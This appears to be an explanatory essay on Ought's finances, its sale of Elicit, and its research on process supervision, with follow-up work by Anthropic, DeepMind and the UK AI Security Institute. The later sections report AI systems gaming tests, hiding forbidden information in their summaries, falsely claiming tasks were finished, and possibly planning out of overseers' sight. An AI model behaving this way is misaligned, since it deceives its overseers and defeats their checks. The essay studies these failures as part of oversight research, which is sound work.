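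Another participant asked whether speeding up research was a good idea, given that some of that research would aim to make AI more powerful. In comments elsewhere, Stuhlmüller accepted that Elicit might contribute something to AI capabilities but expected it to reduce the overall risk, because it would also improve thinking about safety and draw developers toward a safer way of building AI. He argued that if Elicit were useful enough to matter for capabilities, it would be just as useful for safety.

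The last step holds only if Elicit helps safety researchers more than capabilities researchers. If it made both kinds of research 10 percent faster, dangerous systems and the means of controlling them would both arrive sooner, in the same order as before. Stuhlmüller saw this and said that Ought would focus on supporting safety research, but he admitted it was "not doing this very well today." In practice, Elicit was built for reviews of empirical studies, which matter more in medicine and social science than in machine learning. It therefore probably had little effect on AI capabilities in those years, and little direct effect on alignment research.

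Ought was more confident about misuse. One concern was that good reasoning could also help someone design military robots or propaganda. Ought replied that tools made for those purposes would work better, and that it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit. That answer depended on whoever controlled Elicit continuing to care about misuse.

When asked why it did not work on alignment directly, Ought said that different groups should try different approaches. It said its own agenda was unusually well suited to a product because the agenda needed people who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to solve. It also said the team liked building things. This is a reasonable defense of Ought's choice, but it leaves open whether a donor interested only in alignment should have paid for the work.

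### Money after 2020

Funders other than Open Philanthropy paid for much of Elicit's later growth. According to a tally on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, by July 2022 Ought had received nearly $800,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including the 2019 round, and $5 million from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The FTX grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought combined.

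FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 raised the question of whether charities should return its money. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, announced that it would return $1.25 million, saying in a statement preserved by the Longterm Wiki that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Christiano was also on Ought's board, but Ought's *Updates*, the full list of its announcements, contains nothing about the FTX grant.

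The tax filings collected by ProPublica and by Civic Intelligence, a similar site, offer a clue.

| Year ending February | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $796,178 | $1,559,266 | $3,767,971 |
| 2023 | $5,063,386 | $3,124,620 | $5,706,738 |
| 2024 | $2,159,515 | $2,409,810 | $1,956,145 |
| 2025 | $8,185,576 | $43,510 | $10,098,211 |

Ought received $5,002,325 in contributions in the year to February 2023. The public version of the filing withholds the donors' names, but the FTX grant very likely made up almost all of this sum. In the following year Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million, although it reported a loss of only $250,000. The other $3.5 million of the fall did not appear in that year's income or expenses. Ought may have returned most of the FTX grant, which it had booked as income a year earlier. That would account for the difference, but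 it is only a guess, since the published totals come without an explanation.

### The sale

In September 2023 Ought announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which Stuhlmüller runs. Ought received an equity stake in it and planned to keep its operations minimal for the next few years.

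A year earlier, Ought had expected to cover its costs with donations from researchers and perhaps some commercial spin-offs. Stuhlmüller had pointed out that a nonprofit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. But running Elicit had become expensive. Ought's expenses doubled to $3.1 million in the year to February 2023, including $1.1 million for information technology. Ought would also have struggled to replace a donor as large as FTX. The board's own reason for the sale was that a company could raise money and expand Elicit in ways a nonprofit could not. Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by the venture fund Fifty Years, with smaller investors including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

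In a sale like this, the people who run a charity might sell its assets too cheaply to a company of their own. According to the board, three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company made the decision: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had joined in May 2023. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. Evans had replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive of Ought in August.

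These were sensible precautions, but Stuhlmüller had more formal power over Ought than the announcement suggests. In its filing for the year to February 2023, reproduced by Civic Intelligence, Ought named him as its sole member, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. Unless Ought changed these rules before September, Stuhlmüller, the future head of the buyer, could replace the directors who were negotiating with him. There is no sign that he used this power to influence the price. The board did not publish the valuation, the price or the size of Ought's stake, though doing so would have removed most of the doubt.

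Ought's filing for the year of the sale, as shown on ProPublica, lists no income from sales of assets, which suggests that Ought was paid in shares. Its total assets at the end of that year were less than $2 million, so it must have valued any shares at less than that in its books.

Ought's donors had no direct claim on Elicit. Donations had paid for the software and for the years of work that made it attractive to investors, but only the charity received shares. One donor, the Future of Life Institute, had published a general-support grant of $358,000 to Ought in July 2023, less than three months before the sale. Ought must use whatever it earns from its stake for its charitable purpose, so donors can hope, at most, that Elicit's success will one day pay for more research. The board said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

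### Elicit and Ought since the sale

Elicit grew from more than 200,000 monthly users at the time of the sale to more than 400,000 in February 2025. That month it announced a further $22 million in funding, led by Spark Capital and Footwork, at a valuation of $100 million. At that valuation, a stake of a little over 3 percent would have been worth as much on paper as everything Open Philanthropy gave to Ought. Elicit now covers more than 138 million papers and over 545,000 clinical trial records, and offers both a free version and paid subscriptions.

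Elicit's stated purpose still resembles Ought's argument about better reasoning. In its 2025 funding announcement, Elicit warned that AI could transform the world economy as early as 2027, and said that institutions lacked the tools to gather evidence and make important decisions during such a change. It planned to expand from academic research to decision-making in companies and other organizations. Ought had also argued that decomposition could be a safer way to train AI, which was the part of its case specific to alignment. Elicit mentioned neither this idea nor any plan to test it, though it could have been pursuing such research without including it in a funding announcement.

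Ought has remained almost inactive. It spent $43,510 in the year to February 2025 but took in $8.2 million. It may have sold some of its Elicit shares, recorded payment for the 2023 sale late or received a large gift. A higher valuation for Elicit would not explain the revenue, because the tax form excludes unrealized gains. By February 2025, Ought had $10.1 million in net assets, more than three times the total of Open Philanthropy's grants. If it can turn those assets into cash, they would cover three years of work at its highest past rate of spending. As of January 2026, the sale of Elicit was the newest item on Ought's list of updates.

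## Supervising reasoning steps in language models: Ought's tests and later work

Ought made its fullest case for decomposition in April 2022, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Stuhlmüller and Byun placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process supervision to outcome supervision. Under process supervision, which Ought wanted to use in Elicit, people check or reward the separate steps of the work. Outcome supervision trains a system end to end for the final result.

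A question-answering system could be at either end. Developers could train separate models to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarize them, with human examples for each job. Or they could train a single network to turn questions into answers. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browsed the web, fell in between because it searched in recognizable steps but learned whichever queries led to highly rated answers.

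A system can have parts with meaningful names without being process-based. DeepMind trained all the parts of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, together to win games. Its "dynamics network", which looks like a model of how the game works, therefore need not represent anything a player would recognize.

### The argument

Ought's first premise, familiar from its work on forecasting, was that many important tasks have no usable outcome data. This is hard to dispute, but it only means that people can't supervise such tasks by outcome. It doesn't show that supervising the steps would work, because people who cannot observe the outcome may also be wrong about which steps lead to a good one.

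The second premise was that a capable system will game whatever measure its developers use. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward results that seem good. If the easiest way to make results seem good is to corrupt an institution or tamper with a sensor, a sufficiently capable system will eventually do that.

Third, Ought argued that developers could avoid both problems by building systems from steps they understood. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. But a person who checks single steps can be fooled, as the film-review judges were. The method also works only if long tasks can be split into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought called splitting tasks this way the fundamental problem to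 solve, and its experiments with people had left it open.

Ought wrote that there were "almost no new ideas here" and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher. It also conceded that the history of machine learning was evidence against its approach. Early vision and language programs had used structured steps, but end-to-end systems had replaced them and performed much better.

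Ought expected developers to remain under pressure to train systems on overall results. Training a system's understandable steps together on one such score usually improves that score, but the steps soon lose their separate meanings. Ought hoped that one component of a process-based system could reject changes that blurred the others' roles, but acknowledged that this defense was narrow. It recommended developing process-based methods early, so that developers would have an alternative if the first advanced systems caused trouble.

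### Objections from Vendrov and Byrnes

In comments under the post, Ivan Vendrov asked why anyone running such a system would add a component to protect the meaning of its steps when they would face strong pressure to optimize for the final result. Vendrov thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost. A maker of robotic arms, for example, could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the cost of training both with many other manufacturers. This would preserve some modules, but only as long as sharing them was cheaper than training a new system.

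Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. If a developer trains a model for a known result in a known environment, its failures may be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. People might then do better to focus their limited attention on specifying the result. This is a good objection to the claim that small steps automatically make a large system understandable, but it is less persuasive for tasks where nobody can specify the result well, which were the tasks Ought cared about most.

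Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He imagined an AI system working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in cars. The system thinks, prints out a proposed step, carries it out and thinks again, while people audit some of the printouts. The printouts may look like a full account of the work, but the system could be planning something else while it thinks. Byrnes wanted "a plan, not a hope" for ensuring that nothing dangerous happened during that thinking.

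Byrnes's essay mostly covers a version of the idea that he had discussed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In Karnofsky's version, the system may think for hours unobserved, but developers never reward it for what its actions later cause in the world. Byrnes thought Ought's version relied instead on limiting the amount of hidden thinking in each step. He did not evaluate Ought's version in detail.

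Byrnes did, however, describe a dilemma that applies to Ought. If each step involves only a little hidden thinking, he was not worried about a secret plan, but he doubted that the system could do much useful work. If each step involves a lot, the danger returns. To answer him, Ought would have to show empirically that many small steps can add up to difficult work. Byrnes expected the approach to greatly reduce the performance of advanced systems, though he thought it might have no effect on the models of 2023 or even improve them.

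### Iterated decomposition

Ought tested its approach on Elicit's own tasks. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described a five-step workflow for a human developer:

1. Split the task into a few simple parts that a language model can do.
2. Run the program on papers for which the correct answers are known.
3. Score the results.
4. Trace the wrong answers to the part that failed.
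5. Improve that part, by splitting it further or changing its instructions, for example, and return to the second step.

For the fourth step, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source debugger. It records every call to a language model and displays the calls as a tree, so a developer can open any call and read its input and output. It works even for programs that make thousands of calls.

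Ought started with the method Elicit already used. A small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered the question from the top paragraph alone. Ought's first two sets of questions were about randomized trials, including what placebo a trial used and how well participants in each treatment group kept to the treatment. The third set came from QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on language processing. All results are from held-out test sets.

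| Task | Test answers | Elicit's method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the trial arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants adhere? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but some of the tests were small or easy. The number of placebos described correctly rose from 5 to 13. In the adherence test, the papers had no adherence information for 79 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right about 59 percent of the time, more often than Elicit's method. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent on whether there was a placebo, though it described only 10 percent of the placebos correctly.

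The case for ICE is stronger. Ought found that in all 14 trials that Elicit's method had misclassified, the first stage had missed the clearest passage about the placebo. Its new program therefore looked for placebos in two ways: by describing each arm of the trial, as a careful reader might, and by checking every paragraph separately. The traces showed that almost all the improvement came from checking paragraphs, and very little from the more elaborate reasoning about arms. A developer looking only at the final score would not have known this, so the result partly answers Vendrov, at least for programs of this size.

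It is less clear how much splitting the task helped. Elicit's original method already had two stages, selecting text and then answering. In the adherence and QASPER tests, the best program kept those stages but selected several paragraphs instead of one and showed the model worked examples. For adherence, better selection raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent, and the examples raised it to 70. Ought tried several other changes that helped less. The same combination also did best on QASPER, which is some evidence that its success was not just luck. But Ought did not compare its programs with a model trained end to end for the same tasks, so the results cannot show which approach would do better.

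The larger limitation for alignment is that the developers always had the correct answers, which they used to find mistakes and decide which changes to keep. They were therefore improving the steps with the help of outcome data. Reppert and colleagues showed that this makes debugging easier, but they did not test whether people can supervise work whose results they cannot check, which scalable oversight requires. They thought process supervision was ahead in early 2023 because language models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go, but that without better tools outcome-based training would "eventually crush" it.

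### Two studies from Elicit

After the sale in September 2023, Stuhlmüller continued some of this research at Elicit. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) tried to catch false statements in summaries of academic papers. Their program splits a summary into claims, has a language model estimate the probability that the sources support each one, and multiplies the probabilities. For example, if errors in different claims are independent, ten claims that each have a 95 percent chance of being supported give the whole summary a 60 percent chance of being correct.

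GPT-4 was right 76.2 percent of the time with the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a summary contains an invented detail. It scored 75.5 percent when asked to reason step by step in a single response, so splitting barely helped. Splitting helped the weaker ChatGPT more, raising its accuracy from 61.2 to 71.2 percent.

George and Stuhlmüller also gave the criticisms of individual claims back to the models and asked for a revised summary. For GPT-4, the estimated number of unsupported claims per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46. But the same method produced both estimates, and when the researchers checked claims that GPT-4 had flagged, they agreed with it only 66 percent of the time. Contractors without specialist knowledge were not a reliable alternative, as they agreed on unsupported claims only 38 percent of the time. Ought had already seen this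 problem with its film-review judges.

Elicit's other study tested debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 post by Stuhlmüller's team, the weaker GPT-3.5 judged arguments between two copies of GPT-4o. After training on 500 debates, it chose correctly in 73 percent of 1,000 new ones, compared with 69 percent for a version trained on the same questions without debates. When the debaters picked the best of four possible replies at each turn, the judge's accuracy rose to 75 percent. GPT-4o mini improved from 73 to about 80 percent.

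These are modest but real gains for a judge weaker than the debaters. Without the training, debates did not help GPT-3.5 at all. Because the training used the correct answers, the study, like *Iterated Decomposition*, left open what to do when nobody has them.

### What other laboratories took up

Anthropic published the clearest follow-up to Ought's ideas. Language models often write out a chain of thought before answering, but their answers do not always depend on it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked whether splitting a question into parts would make the written reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. They credited Stuhlmüller with the factored cognition hypothesis and also cited *Iterated Decomposition* and an Ought software tutorial.

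In their factored method, a model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context that doesn't include the original question. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it generates a subquestion about when each band formed, answers them separately with 1996 and 2004, and combines the answers. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model related to Claude 1.3.

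| | Chain of thought | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted into the reasoning | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 9.2 points |

The model evidently relied more on its written steps when it had answered them separately, and a misleading hint had less chance to influence them. This is some of the best evidence that Byrnes's worry can be reduced, though not removed, by controlling what a model sees at each step. Answering the steps separately lowered accuracy by about four points, and the researchers tested only one model on four fairly simple sets of questions. They also could not observe the model's real reasoning directly.

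OpenAI's work on process supervision came mainly from another line of research. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in math word problems. Step feedback made the reasoning more accurate but required more human labeling. In 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman and colleagues trained one model to grade each step of a solution and another to grade whole solutions by their final answers. Each grader then picked the best of many attempts at competition math problems. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems and the other grader for 72 percent. This was a success for process supervision, but on problems whose final answers anyone can check against an answer key.

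Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) went further in separating supervision from outcomes. It studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s′*), where *r* is the immediate reward and *V*(*s′*) is the total reward expected from the next situation onward. The system can therefore learn to take actions now that set up a reward hack later. MONA replaces *V*(*s′*) with *A*(*s*, *a*), an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without observing its results. The system can still learn long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

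In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and another if its program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, so its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it wrote useful tests and better programs. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then used its own summary to decide whether to approve them. Nationality predicted repayment perfectly, but the model was not supposed to reveal it in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the wording and scored almost perfectly. The model trained with MONA scored about 70 percent, roughly the best possible without that information.

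Both training methods used the same rewards for each step, so rewarding steps was not enough to prevent the tricks. The important change was to stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. This refines Ought's argument, which had concentrated on making steps understandable. MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, and it also keeps a system from learning good strategies that people would not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

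Ought probably deserves little credit for MONA. Byrnes identified the method with Karnofsky's version of process supervision, which he had distinguished from Ought's. Farquhar and colleagues' survey of related research credits earlier work by Christiano and Uesato and does not mention Ought. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's (2025) blog post about MONA, one of the paper's authors recalled getting the idea from Christiano or his writings, and also through Uesato. Ought had named the same two people as its main sources in 2022, so shared origins better explain the resemblance.

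### How developers train reasoning models

Since late 2024, the leading AI companies have built reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed report on how it trained one, called R1. For the first version, R1-Zero, it used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the required format, but did not grade the steps in between. It had also tried grading each step, but reported that it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and that the model could easily exploit the grader.

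Training on checkable results remained central in 2026. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are skeptical of the hope that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of largely verifiable tasks will also make models good at tasks that are hard to check. They think models write well, for example, because people can judge writing and give useful feedback. Companies still use feedback from people and other models alongside checkable answers, but they do not publish full details of their training, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each kind of supervision contributes.

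Ought's forecast about performance has held up well. For problems with checkable answers, outcome-based training produced the major advance, and step-by-step grading did not become the standard method. Models also show signs of the gaming that Ought feared. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. These tasks were designed to tempt the models, and the figures do not isolate the effect of outcome-based training.

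But reasoning models trained on outcomes still write out much of their thinking, though Ought's contrast between the two approaches might have suggested they wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state bad intentions there. Developers can read these chains of thought without rewarding them, and rewarding them could be harmful, because a model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader while continuing to misbehave. Being able to read the reasoning is still less than Ought wanted, since nobody has established that each step does what it appears to do.

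### Decomposition and alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, return to the original question in a setting where correct answers are scarce. Some AI companies hope to use AI agents to do alignment research and help decide whether the next, more capable model is safe. The researchers call much of this work fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and even experts may judge it badly. Even without trying to deceive anyone, an agent could produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that nobody notices.

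Splitting the assessment into smaller questions might help, but some of those questions would be fuzzy too. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model apply to a much larger one, and two experts could read every detail and still disagree. Decomposition is useful here only if people can judge the smaller questions more reliably than the large one. Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

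Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If their errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance is 10 percent. Factored Verification multiplied its probabilities as if errors were independent, which was a reasonable shortcut for checking summaries. In a safety assessment, the same shortcut could make a dangerous model look almost certainly safe. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on problems that only experts can judge, to find out whether decomposition helps before researchers have to rely on it.
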